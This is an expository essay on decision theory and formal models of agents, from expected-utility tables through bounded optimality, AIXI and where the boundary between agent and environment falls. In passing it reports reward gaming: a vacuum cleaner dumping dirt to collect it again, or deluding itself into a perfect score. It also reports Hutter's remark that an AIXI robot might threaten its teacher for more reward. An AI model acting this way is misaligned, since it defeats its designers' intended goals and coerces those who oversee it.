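# Formal Models of Agents and What Makes Two Decision Problems the Same

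## What is a decision problem, and what has to be stated to fix one?

A decision problem is a situation in which an agent must choose among several actions, usually without knowing everything that affects their outcomes. The agent may be a person, a company, a robot or a computer program. Philosophers, economists, statisticians and computer scientists have all contributed to decision theory, the study of how such an agent should choose. They mostly write problems as tables, but they agree less about when two tables describe the same problem, and some long-running disputes in the field depend partly on that question.

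### The table of options, states and outcomes

Someone is about to go for a long walk and cannot tell whether it will rain. She can take an umbrella or leave it at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the subject with this case. With slightly different numbers it looks like this:

| | Rain (probability 0.3) | No rain (probability 0.7) |
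|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, umbrella in use: 7 | dry, umbrella to carry: 8 |
| Leave it at home | soaked: 0 | dry, hands free: 10 |

Each row is an *option*, an alternative the agent can choose. Each column is a *state*, a way the world might be that affects what an option leads to and that the agent may be uncertain about. The states must be mutually exclusive and together cover every possibility. Each cell holds an *outcome*, the result of that option in that state, described in as much detail as the agent's preferences require.

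The numbers represent the walker's own beliefs and preferences. Her *probability* for a state measures how confident she is that it obtains. Her *utility* for an outcome measures how much she prefers it to the others, and it need not be an amount of money or pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how gambles give utilities a meaning, an idea that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926. We assign any two numbers to the best and worst outcomes, here 10 and 0, and then find the gamble between them that she would like exactly as much as the outcome we want to measure. Using the umbrella gets a 7 because she would be just as content with a 70 per cent chance of a dry walk with her hands free and a 30 per cent chance of a soaking.

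The *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities in its row, weighted by the probabilities of the columns:

EU(option) = sum over states of P(state) × U(outcome of the option in that state)

EU(take) = 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.7

EU(leave) = 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0

Standard decision theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility, so she takes the umbrella, though the margin is fairly thin. Taking the umbrella is better whenever the chance of rain exceeds 2/9, or about 22 per cent.

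To get that advice, someone had to state the options, the states, the outcomes, the utilities and the probabilities. The resulting table may include details that aren't part of the problem, and it may leave out details that are. We can find out by changing the table and checking whether the problem stays the same.

### One change at a time

If we double every utility and add 5, the expected utilities become 20.4 and 19, but the walker's preferences stay the same, just as a room stays the same when its temperature is read in Fahrenheit. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant is called a *positive linear transformation*, and it never changes which action has the highest expected utility.

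If we lower the two umbrella outcomes in the first table from 7 and 8 to 4 and 5, she still ranks the four outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.7 against 7.0 for leaving it, so she should leave it. In the encyclopedia's own umbrella case, two sets of utilities also rank the outcomes alike but lead to opposite advice. Defenders of expected utility theory hold that the two sets represent different preferences, since otherwise the theory would give inconsistent answers to the same question. On this view, how strongly she minds carrying the umbrella is part of the decision problem, so a change in that strength changes the problem even when her ranking stays the same.

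Adding 5 to both outcomes in the rain column, and nothing elsewhere, is harder to classify. The expected utilities rise to 9.2 and 8.5, but the gap stays at 0.7, and the same option comes out ahead as before whatever the chance of rain. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?*, asked how much of a problem an observer could reconstruct from the way an agent ranks sources of information. The observer cannot detect a bonus that depends on the state and not on the action. For the choice between umbrella and no umbrella, then, the two tables are the same problem. But they describe women with different preferences about the weather. With an umbrella in her hand, the first prefers a clear sky to rain by 8 to 7, while the second prefers rain by 12 to 8. If each were holding an umbrella and could press a button to make it rain, only the second would press it.

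We can also change the options. Suppose she owns two umbrellas that are alike in every respect she cares about, so the table gains a duplicate row. Or suppose she could carry an umbrella without opening it, which is worth −1 in rain and 8 otherwise. No belief about the weather would make that her best choice. Whitmeyer calls an action *undominated* if some belief makes it strictly better than every other, and his method recovers only the undominated actions, up to relabelling and duplication. By that standard, neither extra row changes the problem. Adding a raincoat worth 6 in rain and 9 in the dry does change it. The raincoat's expected utility is 8.1, which beats the umbrella's. The problem is new even for someone who puts the probability of rain at 0.6 and would still take the umbrella.

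Columns can also be split. Splitting "no rain" into sun and cloud is harmless if the walker divides her 0.7 between them. But if she has no figure for rain and spreads her confidence evenly over the columns she sees, the split can change her decision. With two columns, rain and no rain, she gives rain 1/2 and takes the umbrella. With rain and four kinds of dry weather, she gives rain 1/5, which is below the threshold of 2/9, and leaves the umbrella at home. The dispute in *Rival formalizations of a decision problem* is similar. One side merges Los Angeles and New York into a single possibility, "America", to set against Paris, and the other replies that the merger discards information and so changes the problem. The reply seems right as far as it goes, because if every column gets equal confidence, choosing the columns also fixes the probabilities.

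Now let her hear a forecast before she decides. In artint.info's *Sequential Decisions*, part of an online textbook of artificial intelligence, the forecast is sunny, cloudy or rainy, with these probabilities:

| | "Sunny" | "Cloudy" | "Rainy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| If it rains | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| If it does not | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The figure of 0.3 is now her *prior*, the probability she holds before she makes the observation. What she needs afterwards is a *conditional probability*, the probability of rain given what she heard. The ratio definition is P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), so for a rainy forecast she gets

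P(rain | "rainy") = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72

The same sum gives about 0.35 after "cloudy" and 0.08 after "sunny".

She can also decide in advance by choosing a *policy*, a rule that fixes an action for every observation she might make. With three forecasts and two actions, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies. Her best one is to leave the umbrella at home if the forecast is sunny and take it otherwise, since only the sunny forecast brings the chance of rain below 22 per cent. This policy has an expected utility of about 8.4. The new problem contains the old one, because "always take" and "always leave" are two of the eight policies and still have expected utilities of 7.7 and 7.0. The forecast is useful to her because it makes the other six policies available, including the best one. The textbook's own walker hears the same forecasts about the same weather but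 minds carrying an umbrella far more, so her best policy is to take it only when the forecast is rainy.

A specification has to include how likely she was to hear the forecast in each state, as well as what she heard. A different source with the same record of hits and misses as the weather service would leave every number above unchanged, even if that source were an old sailor's aching knee. But if the forecast came from a broadcaster who announces sunshine every day, hearing "sunny" would give her no information. Her probability of rain would stay at 0.3 and she should take the umbrella, whereas she should leave it after hearing "sunny" from the weather service.

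One more change leaves every number in the first table the same. Suppose the water comes from a neighbour's sprinkler. Before she sets out, the neighbour predicts whether she will carry an umbrella, seldom wrongly, and turns the sprinkler on only if he expects that she will. At the outset she thinks it 0.3 likely that the sprinkler is on. The options, utilities and prior are as before, so the expected utilities are still 7.7 and 7.0. But the sprinkler is almost certainly on given that she takes the umbrella and almost certainly off given that she leaves it, so she can expect about 7 if she takes it and about 10 if she leaves it. The case takes its central feature from Newcomb's problem, in which a prediction of the agent's choice is itself the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the resulting debate over whether to weight outcomes by these conditional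 probabilities or by probabilities that track only what the choice would cause. On either view, the table omits how the state is connected to the choice. The *configuration* of a problem is the way nature, other agents and any predictions of the agent are connected to what it observes and to the payoffs.

### Individuating a problem

Published definitions of a decision problem disagree about which differences between two descriptions make them descriptions of different problems. The simplest definition comes from choice theory, where a problem is just a set of alternatives, here {take, leave}, so changing the weather or the utilities does not make a new problem. *On Rational Choice and the Representation of Decision Problems* (2018) points out that this set leaves out how the alternatives are presented, as when an online shop shows its customers one item at a time. Whitmeyer defines a problem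 as a set of states, a set of actions and a utility function. His definition does not include the prior, so lowering the chance of rain from 0.3 to 0.1 leaves the problem the same, even though it changes which action is best. In *Great Expectations. Part II*, Chu and Halpern define a *decision situation* as the acts, states and consequences, and a *decision problem* as a situation together with the agent's tastes and (where they matter) beliefs. Two walkers who differ in how much they mind carrying an umbrella are therefore in the same situation but face different problems.

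These definitions do not really compete, because each holds fixed what its purpose requires. Whitmeyer wants to vary the information while keeping the problem fixed, whereas Chu and Halpern want to vary the rule for choosing.

It is harder to say where the table comes from. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) observes that most interesting problems come without a list of states or outcomes. In its theory, the agent has preferences over choices as worded, and the states and outcomes, like the probabilities and utilities, are part of how the agent makes sense of those choices. If so, two people who read the same words may face different problems. The chapter *Decision Problems* is more relaxed and allows many tables for one problem. A useful table includes the features to which the choice is sensitive, such as rain, and omits dust storms on Mars. The solution should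 then be the same whichever permissible table the agent uses.

Psychologists hold people to a similar standard. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman call it invariance, the requirement that preferences not change when only the description of a problem changes. They report that people's preferences often do change. But this violates invariance only if both descriptions are of the same problem, which has to be established first.

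Any test of consistency also depends on which decision problems count as the same. If the walker takes her umbrella on Monday and leaves it on Tuesday after an identical forecast, a critic may accuse her of inconsistency. She can fairly reply that on Tuesday she had a heavy bag to carry. But if she may also reply that it was Tuesday, no one could ever show that her choices were inconsistent. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* credits the philosopher John Broome with the worry that finer and finer descriptions of outcomes can empty the requirements of rationality of content. Advice depends on sameness too, since a solution to one case applies to another only if nothing relevant differs. According to *Decision Theory is multifaceted*, it may be impossible to identify a correct answer to some puzzles without details that the usual telling omits.

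### The agent behind the table

Writers on artificial intelligence commonly describe an agent as having four components, which the standard formal model expresses mathematically. An agent has *sensors*, which receive information that may be noisy or wrong, *actuators*, which act on the world, *preferences*, and a *decision procedure*, a rule that takes its beliefs, its preferences and the currently available options and returns a choice. An agent can be very simple. artint.info's *Agents Situated in Environments* counts a thermostat as one, because it senses the temperature and switches a heater on or off, and its design embodies a preference for a pleasant room, even though the thermostat arguably does not know this.

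The walker's actuators limit the rows of her table, her sensors limit what her policy can depend on, and her preferences supply the utilities. The table does not include her decision procedure. Chu and Halpern accordingly treat a decision rule as a function that takes a whole problem as input and returns a ranking of the acts, which allows a fair comparison of rules. In the version where taking the umbrella is worth 4 in rain and 5 in the dry, a walker who maximises expected utility leaves it, because leaving it has an expected utility of 7.0 and taking it has 4.7. A walker who uses *maximin*, which picks the option with the best worst case, takes it, because her worst outcome is 4 with the umbrella and 0 without it. Both walkers face the same problem, so any difference in how they fare is due to their procedures.

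Now suppose the neighbour with the sprinkler predicts both walkers correctly, and each relies on the table with its 0.3. The maximin walker takes her umbrella, finds the sprinkler running and gets 4. The other walker leaves hers at home, finds the sprinkler off and gets 10. Both started from the same table, but the neighbour set the sprinkler differently for each because their procedures differed, so it is no longer obvious that they faced the same problem.

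## How does the standard model represent an agent in an environment?

The umbrella table does not represent the procedure the walker uses to choose. Researchers in artificial intelligence need a model that does, because someone who builds a machine has to write its procedure. Most of them start from a textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. The definition excludes very little. We could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 after someone types 2 + 2, though the chapter adds that this would hardly help us understand calculators.

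Russell and Norvig ask the designer to first describe the task under four headings: performance measure, environment, actuators and sensors. For an automated taxi, the performance measure covers safety, speed, legality, comfort and profit. The environment contains roads, traffic, pedestrians and customers. The actuators include the steering, accelerator, brake and horn, and the sensors include cameras, a speedometer and satellite positioning. None of the headings covers what the agent knows at the start, although the chapter lists prior knowledge as one of the things rational action depends on. For example, a vacuum cleaner that knows the layout of its two squares can simply clean them, but one that doesn't has to explore.

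### From percepts to actions

Russell and Subramanian (1995) formalized this picture in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. Their example is an automatic mail sorter, which scans the address on each letter and drops the letter into a bin. Time runs in steps 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step the sorter receives one *percept* from a set **O**, such as an image of an envelope, and performs one action from a set **A**. It can send the letter to a particular bin, reject it, or do nothing (a *null action*).

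The *agent function* f maps everything the agent has perceived so far to its next action:

A(t) = f(O(0), O(1), …, O(t))

The function f is a policy like the walker's, but it has to cover every sequence of images the sorter might receive instead of just three forecasts. The function doesn't need past actions as an input, because f and the earlier percepts already determine them.

An *environment* E consists of a set **X** of environment states, an initial state, and two functions. The *transition function* fₑ takes the current action and environment state and returns the next environment state. The *perceptual filter* fₚ takes an environment state and returns a percept.

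X(t+1) = fₑ(A(t), X(t))

O(t) = fₚ(X(t))

Suppose a letter for Leeds is in the scanner. The environment state also includes the letters waiting behind it, but the filter passes on only the image. The agent function turns the image into an action, the transition function turns the action and the old state into a new state, and the cycle repeats. An agent function and an environment therefore determine a history of environment states, which Russell and Subramanian write as effects(f, E). They leave out chance to keep the notation simple, but their results don't depend on this simplification.

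To judge the agent, they add a utility function U, which gives a number to each history of environment states. The value of an agent function is the utility of the history it produces:

V(f, E) = U(effects(f, E))

A designer may not know which environment the agent will meet. She then gives each environment in a set **E** a probability p(E) and takes the average:

V(f, **E**) = sum over environments of p(E) × V(f, E)

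This has the same form as the expected utility of the umbrella, except that the rows of the table are now agent functions and the columns are whole environments. The probabilities are the prior, which the four headings did not include.

### The program and the machine

So far nothing describes how the agent produces its actions. Russell and Subramanian divide a physical agent into an *architecture* M, the machine, and an *agent program* l, one of the programs that the machine can run. In each time step the architecture takes the program, its internal state and the current percept, and returns a new internal state and an action:

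(I(t+1), A(t)) = M(l, I(t), O(t))

The internal state I is the program's memory. The program receives only the current percept, so any information it uses from earlier percepts must already be in memory. Running l on M produces an agent function, written Agent(l, M).

Very different programs can produce the same agent function. Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner cleans two squares, and its percept gives its location and whether that square is dirty, so there are four possible percepts. A table of its agent function for 1,000 steps would need more than 10^600 rows. A three-line program produces the same function by sucking up dirt if the current square is dirty and moving to the other square if it is clean.

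One program can also produce different functions on different machines. Suppose two mail-sorting programs, Quick and Thorough, would pick the same bin for any given letter, but Quick takes two steps and Thorough takes six. One letter arrives at step 0 and the next at step 4. The machine jams if a letter hasn't been sorted when the next one arrives, so it jams with Thorough but not with Quick.

| Step | What happens | Quick | Thorough |
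|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leeds letter arrives | null action | null action |
| 2 | Leeds letter still in scanner | Leeds bin | null action |
| 4 | next letter arrives | null action | null action, and the machine jams |
| 6 | | bin for the next letter | Leeds bin, too late |

By step 2 both programs have received the same image three times. Quick's agent function maps that sequence to the Leeds bin and Thorough's maps it to the null action, so the functions differ even though both programs would choose the same bin for the letter. Suppose a correct delivery scores 1, a wrong one 0 and a jam −1, and both programs read 95 per cent of addresses correctly. With a letter every four steps, Quick averages 0.95 per letter and Thorough averages −1. With a letter every ten steps, both would average 0.95, but their agent functions would still differ. On a machine three times as fast, Thorough would act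 at step 2 and implement the same agent function that Quick implements on the old machine.

Comparing only which bin each program recommends would miss all this. Russell and Subramanian use the term *calculative rationality* for a system that eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it began to deliberate. A chess program can meet that standard and still take 10^50 times too long to choose a move.

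They define Feasible(M) as the set of agent functions that some program can implement on the machine M. It is much smaller than the set of computable functions, because a program computes a function if it returns the right output eventually, whereas a feasible function needs the output on time. A *perfectly rational* agent has the best function of all, feasible or not:

f_opt = the f that maximises V(f, **E**)

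For the sorter, the best function drops each letter into the right bin the moment it arrives. No real program does that, since reading an address takes time. A *bounded-optimal* agent instead has the best program that its machine can run:

l_opt = the l that maximises V(Agent(l, M), **E**)

A small example shows how the two standards differ. Russell and Subramanian consider three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, and a signal then makes the machine act on the best answer it has finished. Running the three in order is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, because there is a 0.5 chance that the deadline falls after the first procedure has finished but before the second has, and a 0.3 chance that it falls after the second. The third procedure never finishes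 in time. Running the 7-second procedure alone is worth only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, although it gives the best answers. If the deadline were certain to fall at ten seconds, running that procedure alone would be the best program.

In a simulated mail sorter with 40 neural networks to choose from, the best sequence of networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware when six letters arrived a minute. The simulation covers only a very simple class of programs, and Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve in larger classes. Their argument for choosing among programs doesn't depend on this result, however. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that an agent should take into account the resources that deliberation uses in each decision. But working out how long to deliberate is itself a computation, and may be harder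 than the original problem. A designer can do that work in advance for all the decisions the program will have to make.

### The designer's problem

The utilities in the umbrella table belonged to the walker, but in Russell and Subramanian's model the utility function is external to both the agent and the environment, and it defines the problem the designer has to solve. Quick, for example, may contain no representation of what a correct delivery is worth. By contrast, an encyclopedia entry created by Alex_Altair, a contributor to the Alignment Forum, defines a rational agent as an entity that has a utility function, forms beliefs and evaluates the consequences of its actions. A thermostat or a vacuum cleaner with a three-line program can be an agent without meeting that definition.

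Russell and Subramanian call an environment together with a utility function a *task environment*. Quick and Thorough face the same task environment, since neither the environment nor the utility function depends on the program. Two post offices with identical machines and mail face different task environments if one cares mostly about jams and the other about misdelivered letters. A deadline also belongs mainly to the utility function, because it means that a late action is worth less than a prompt one.

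A carelessly written utility function can reward the wrong behavior. Russell and Norvig warn that a vacuum cleaner rewarded for the dirt it collects could score well by dumping the dirt on the floor and collecting it again. They would reward a clean floor instead. They also score states of the environment rather than the agent's opinion of its own work, since an agent could give itself a perfect score by deluding itself.

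Russell and Subramanian give three conditions under which a designer can treat each letter as a separate decision problem, even though a day's sorting is one long history. Some actions, such as dropping a letter into a bin, must end an *episode*. The utility of the whole history must be the sum of the utilities of its episodes. After each episode, the environment must reset to a state drawn at random from the same distribution, whatever the agent has done. A program that does better on a single episode will then also do better over the whole series.

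The service station in Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, violates this condition. Each customer pays a dollar on arrival. Fast service takes one step and costs the station 50 cents, while slow service is free but has only a one-half chance of finishing in each step. Slow service is better for any one customer considered alone, because the customer has already paid. But long waits damage the station's reputation, and the rate at which customers arrive depends on the longest service time among the last dozen. Always giving fast service earns an average of 50 cents a step, the most any policy can earn. A learning program in the same paper that assumed a fixed arrival rate never tried fast service. Treating each customer as a separate problem changes which service is best, so the long problem is not equivalent to many copies of the short one.

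### Hidden states and unknown environments

Much of the work on *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, uses a special case of this model with chance added. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, by a set of environment states, an initial state and two sets of probabilities:

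P(next state | current state, action)

P(percept | state)

Each percept contains an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent tries to maximise its total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. "Partially observable" means that the percept may not reveal the state. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the observation does reveal the state, so the agent can ignore everything before the latest observation.

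Suppose a clean square has a 10 per cent chance of becoming dirty in each step, and the vacuum cleaner sees only the square it is on. It is now on square A, which is clean. If it last saw square B clean one step ago, the chance that B is dirty now is 0.1. If it last saw B clean three steps ago, the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. The current percept is the same in both cases, but moving to B may be worthwhile only in the second. The best action depends on the history, which is why an agent function takes the whole sequence of percepts as its input.

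We can turn any environment into a POMDP by treating its entire history as its state. We can also represent uncertainty about which environment the agent is in by making the environment's identity a hidden part of the state.

AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, takes this uncertainty as far as it will go. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its action at step k in one line, here with W for the universal computer that runs the programs:

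aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q : W(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that simulates an environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The last sum includes only programs that, given the agent's actions, output exactly the observations o and rewards r. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The square brackets hold the total reward from now until the last step, m. The remaining sums average over possible percepts, and each "max" picks the best action at a later step, when the agent will know more than it does now.

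In a simple example, only two programs are left and the agent will pull a lever twice. In the first environment, pulling left gives a reward of 1 and pulling right gives 0. In the second, the rewards are swapped. If the first program has 3 bits and the second has 5, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which normalize to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The first pull shows which environment is real, because one program predicts the wrong reward and is eliminated. The agent can therefore always get a reward of 1 on the second pull. Starting with left has an expected total reward of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, and starting with right has 1.2, so AIXI starts with left.

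In Russell and Subramanian's terms, AIXI is the perfectly rational agent for the set of all computable environments, with these weights as the prior and total reward as the utility. But AIXI receives its reward as part of its percepts, whereas their sorter never needs to receive its score. Hutter therefore lists threatening the teacher for more reward among the things an AIXI robot might do.

No machine can run AIXI, because it is incomputable. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls this the "big crux", and the measure of intelligence based on AIXI is incomputable too. Hutter described AIXI as *limit-computable*, meaning that a program could approach its choices by revising its answers endlessly. Leike later proved that AIXI is not limit-computable, although some limit-computable agents achieve expected reward arbitrarily close to AIXI's.

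Hutter also claims that AIXI is a complete specification that leaves the user no prior to choose. That seems too strong, because someone still has to choose the universal computer W, which determines the lengths of programs and therefore the prior. On another universal computer, the second lever program might have 3 bits and the first 5, and AIXI would then start with right. The effect can be much worse than one lost reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs universal priors that make AIXI misbehave drastically, and shows that an agent with maximal intelligence by one universal prior can score close to the minimum by another.

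### What the model takes for granted

All these versions assume that fixed channels connect the agent to its environment. Actuators can fail, as can sensors. The chapter *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* points out that an agent controls only the command it sends to its actuators. The model can represent a robot with a broken arm by using a transition function in which commands to the arm have no effect. But the sets of possible commands and percepts stay the same, as does the line between the agent and everything else. Some doubts about the model concern where to draw that line.

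The environment also responds only to the agent's actions. The transition function takes an action and an environment state as inputs, but not the agent's program or memory. The model therefore can't represent a processor that heats the room while it computes, unless we count the heat as one of its actions. Leike's version explicitly requires that percepts not depend on the agent's future actions. The neighbour who sets his sprinkler by predicting the walker's choice doesn't fit easily into such an environment.

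Finally, nothing in the world can read or alter the agent's procedure. Only the architecture updates the program's memory, and the program never changes. Two programs with the same agent function therefore have the same value in every environment. This would no longer hold if an inspector read the code of two such sorters and switched off the one with the longer program, because the sorters would fare differently without having acted differently.

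Leike calls this the *dualistic model* and considers it accurate for a program that plays chess or Go. He thinks a model that doesn't separate the agent from its environment is more appropriate for a robot whose computer is part of the physical world, but in 2016 he found the theory of decision-making in such models underdeveloped. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI toward such models, with agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts.

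## Where does the agent end and its environment begin?

The mail sorter's percept was an image of an envelope, but a real machine would process that image several times before its program used it. A camera chip turns light into pixels, and a second chip may shrink the picture so the program has less data to process. The sorter's percept is the full-size picture if we count the second chip as part of the sorter, and the smaller one if we count the chip as part of the environment. We have a similar choice with actuators, because the sorter's action could be a command to a motor, a movement of the arm, or the letter's fall into the bin. The standard model works with any of these, so whoever builds the model has to choose.

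### Moving the boundary

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) examines what depends on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment. Its opening example is a program that learns to play video games. The game produces large, detailed screens, which programmers commonly shrink before a neural network receives them. The program behaves the same way whether we assign the shrinking step to the agent or to the environment. But the choice does affect the *optimal value function*, written Q*, which much of the theory of reinforcement learning is about. For each state and action, Q* gives the total reward to expect from taking that action and then acting as well as possible.

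Suppose 60 per cent of the sorter's letters are for Leeds and 40 per cent are for Luton. A letter scores 1 in the right bin and 0 in the wrong one. The two addresses look different in the sharp picture but identical in the small one.

| | Percept is the sharp picture | Percept is the small picture |
|---|---|---|
| Q* of the Leeds bin | 1 for a Leeds letter, 0 for a Luton letter | 0.6 |
| Q* of the Luton bin | 0 for a Leeds letter, 1 for a Luton letter | 0.4 |
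| Optimal policy | each letter into its own bin | every letter into the Leeds bin |
| Average score of the optimal policy | 1 | 0.6 |
| Average score of a sorter that always uses the Leeds bin | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The machine, the mail and the scoring are the same in both columns. The last row is also the same, and Jiang points out that this holds for any fixed policy, because we can measure a policy's average score by running it, without deciding where the boundary is. But a sorter that always uses the Leeds bin is 0.4 short of optimal in the first column and optimal in the second.

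The boundary also affects what a theorist can promise about a learning program. In Jiang's smallest example, situations A and B are equally likely and the program has only one possible action, which earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The program can represent only one estimate of its reward, 0.5 in both situations. A standard theorem guarantees it a score of at least

best possible score − 2√(C × (ε + ε′))

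Here C measures how thoroughly the training data cover the available actions, ε is the error from limited data, and ε′ is the average squared gap between Q* and the nearest estimate the program can represent. With one action and unlimited data, C is 1 and ε is 0. If A and B are different percepts, Q* is 1 in one and 0 in the other, so the estimate is wrong by 0.5 each time and ε′ is 0.25. The guarantee is then 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is useless because no score can be below 0. If A and B are the same percept, Q* is 0.5, ε′ is 0 and the guarantee is 0.5. Because there is only one action to choose, the program averages 0.5 in either case.

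Jiang fixes this by stating the theorem's assumptions using only the numbers that the program's own estimates return on ordinary data. The guarantee in this example is then 0.5 wherever we draw the boundary between agent and environment. But Jiang doesn't want theorists to abandon the older analyses, because their stronger assumptions make the mathematics easier.

If we move the boundary between agent and environment far enough outward, the environment no longer behaves randomly. A computer game gets its dice rolls from a random-number generator, and if the state includes the generator's memory, each state and action fully determine what happens next. The optimal policy is then that of a player who knows every roll in advance, and Jiang shows that imitating such a player can be useless to anyone else. Suppose a player goes through one of two doors and then bets on a coin, which lands heads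 90 per cent of the time behind the first door and 50 per cent behind the second. An expert who knows how the coin will land wins behind either door, so she may always choose the second. A player without that knowledge who copies her choice of door would win half the time, but could win 90 per cent of the time by choosing the first door and betting on heads.

### Which systems count as agents

Jiang assumes that there is an agent and asks how far it extends. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that whether a system is an agent at all depends on choices of this kind. They start from a definition with four conditions, which they take largely from a 2009 paper by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. To apply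 the conditions, an observer needs a *reference frame*, which consists of four commitments:

- a boundary between the system and its surroundings
- a reference object, such as a set of causal variables, for deciding whether the system causes its actions
- a principle for telling meaningful goals from meaningless ones
- a choice of which changes in behavior count as adaptation

Abel and colleagues' main example is a thermostat. We could draw its boundary around the switch alone, or include the thermometer, or include the heater as well. On this point they cite Jiang's result and the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. It seems natural to count the stick as part of her when she is using it to feel her way across a dark room, but not when she is carrying it home for the fire.

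For the second condition, they contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. The wall moves, but the energy comes from elsewhere. They make this distinction precise with a causal test from *Discovering Agents* (2023), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues. Roughly, a system passes if changing the effects of its actions would change how it behaves. Suppose we rewire a thermostat's heater so that "on" cools the room. A thermostat that has already been built still switches on when the room is cold, so it fails. But if the causal model also includes a variable for the thermostat's design, the thermostat and its design process together pass, because engineers who knew about the rewiring would have designed it to switch on when the room was hot. Kenton and colleagues say that whether the test finds an agent depends on the variables in the model.

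Goals pose a difficulty because every system behaves as if it had one. A broken thermostat that always outputs "20 degrees" could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Researchers who try to infer an agent's rewards from its behavior meet the same problem, because a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behavior. To rule out such answers, they need a further principle, like a preference for simple explanations. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's principle is to ask how useful it is to explain the system by its goals.

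A working thermostat switches on at 18 degrees and off at 22. It adapts if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule it follows must change, because it always responds to 18 degrees the same way.

Abel and colleagues conclude that the agency of *any* system depends on the frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they say they have neither a formal proof nor a mathematical definition of a frame. The conclusion is broader than the claims that support it. The claim about boundaries covers "nearly all" agents, the claim about adaptation covers "many" systems, and the claim about causes is only that the choice of variables matters in some cases. These claims could all be true even if some systems were agents in every frame that anyone would defend.

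### Arbitrary, or relative to a purpose?

Abel and colleagues describe the choice of frame as arbitrary. Their argument supports this if "arbitrary" means only that the system itself doesn't determine the choice. The question being asked might still determine it. For example, a passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat but moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. If she wants to know when she will arrive, she needs her speed relative to the track.

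The same reasoning applies to the two columns for the mail sorter. If the designer can rewrite the program but can't replace the chip that shrinks the pictures, the second column is the right one for her. If she used the first, she would think her sorter was 0.4 short of optimal and might search for years for a program that doesn't exist. If she can replace the chip, she would wrongly conclude from the second column that there is nothing to improve. Once we know what she can change, the best achievable score is a matter of fact.

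We can also distinguish the two thermostats by our purpose in describing them, such as predicting what the heating will do when someone opens a window. If we treat the working thermostat as trying to keep the room near 20 degrees, we can predict, without knowing the wiring, that the heating will come on. The broken thermostat's output is always the same, and once we know that, treating it as having a goal doesn't improve our predictions.

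Agency therefore seems relative to a purpose rather than arbitrary. Abel and colleagues allow for this view by suggesting that Dennett's principle could become a rule for selecting frames. But no one has shown that a purpose always selects a single frame. For example, whether the thermometer is inside the boundary makes no difference to predicting the heating. The comparison with the train is also imperfect, because physics has an exact rule for converting one speed into the other, and frames of agency have no equivalent yet. Jiang's work supplies a small part of such a rule by identifying some quantities that are the same for every boundary.

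### Agents inside their own world

The designer can choose a boundary to suit her purpose because she is outside the sorter. Choosing one is harder for an agent that has to reason about a world that includes itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the problem with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold a model of the whole game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same materials as the rest of it.

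The standard model describes Alexei well, and AIXI is a mathematical version of him, but Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels. If the sorter's arm reached inside its own casing and damaged a memory chip, the damage would change what the program does next without reaching the program as a percept. Demski and Garrabrant add that a large enough world might contain copies of the agent, which would make it unclear whether the agent controls one body or several.

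Emmy can't hold a complete model of her world either, since it would have to include a model of Emmy as big as Emmy. A memory of 1,000 bits has 2^1000 possible states. A world containing this memory and a lamp that is on or off has 2^1001 possible states, so the memory can't have a different state for each of them. This limits the detail of her model but doesn't rule out self-knowledge. A program can refer to its own complete source code, as one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples does.

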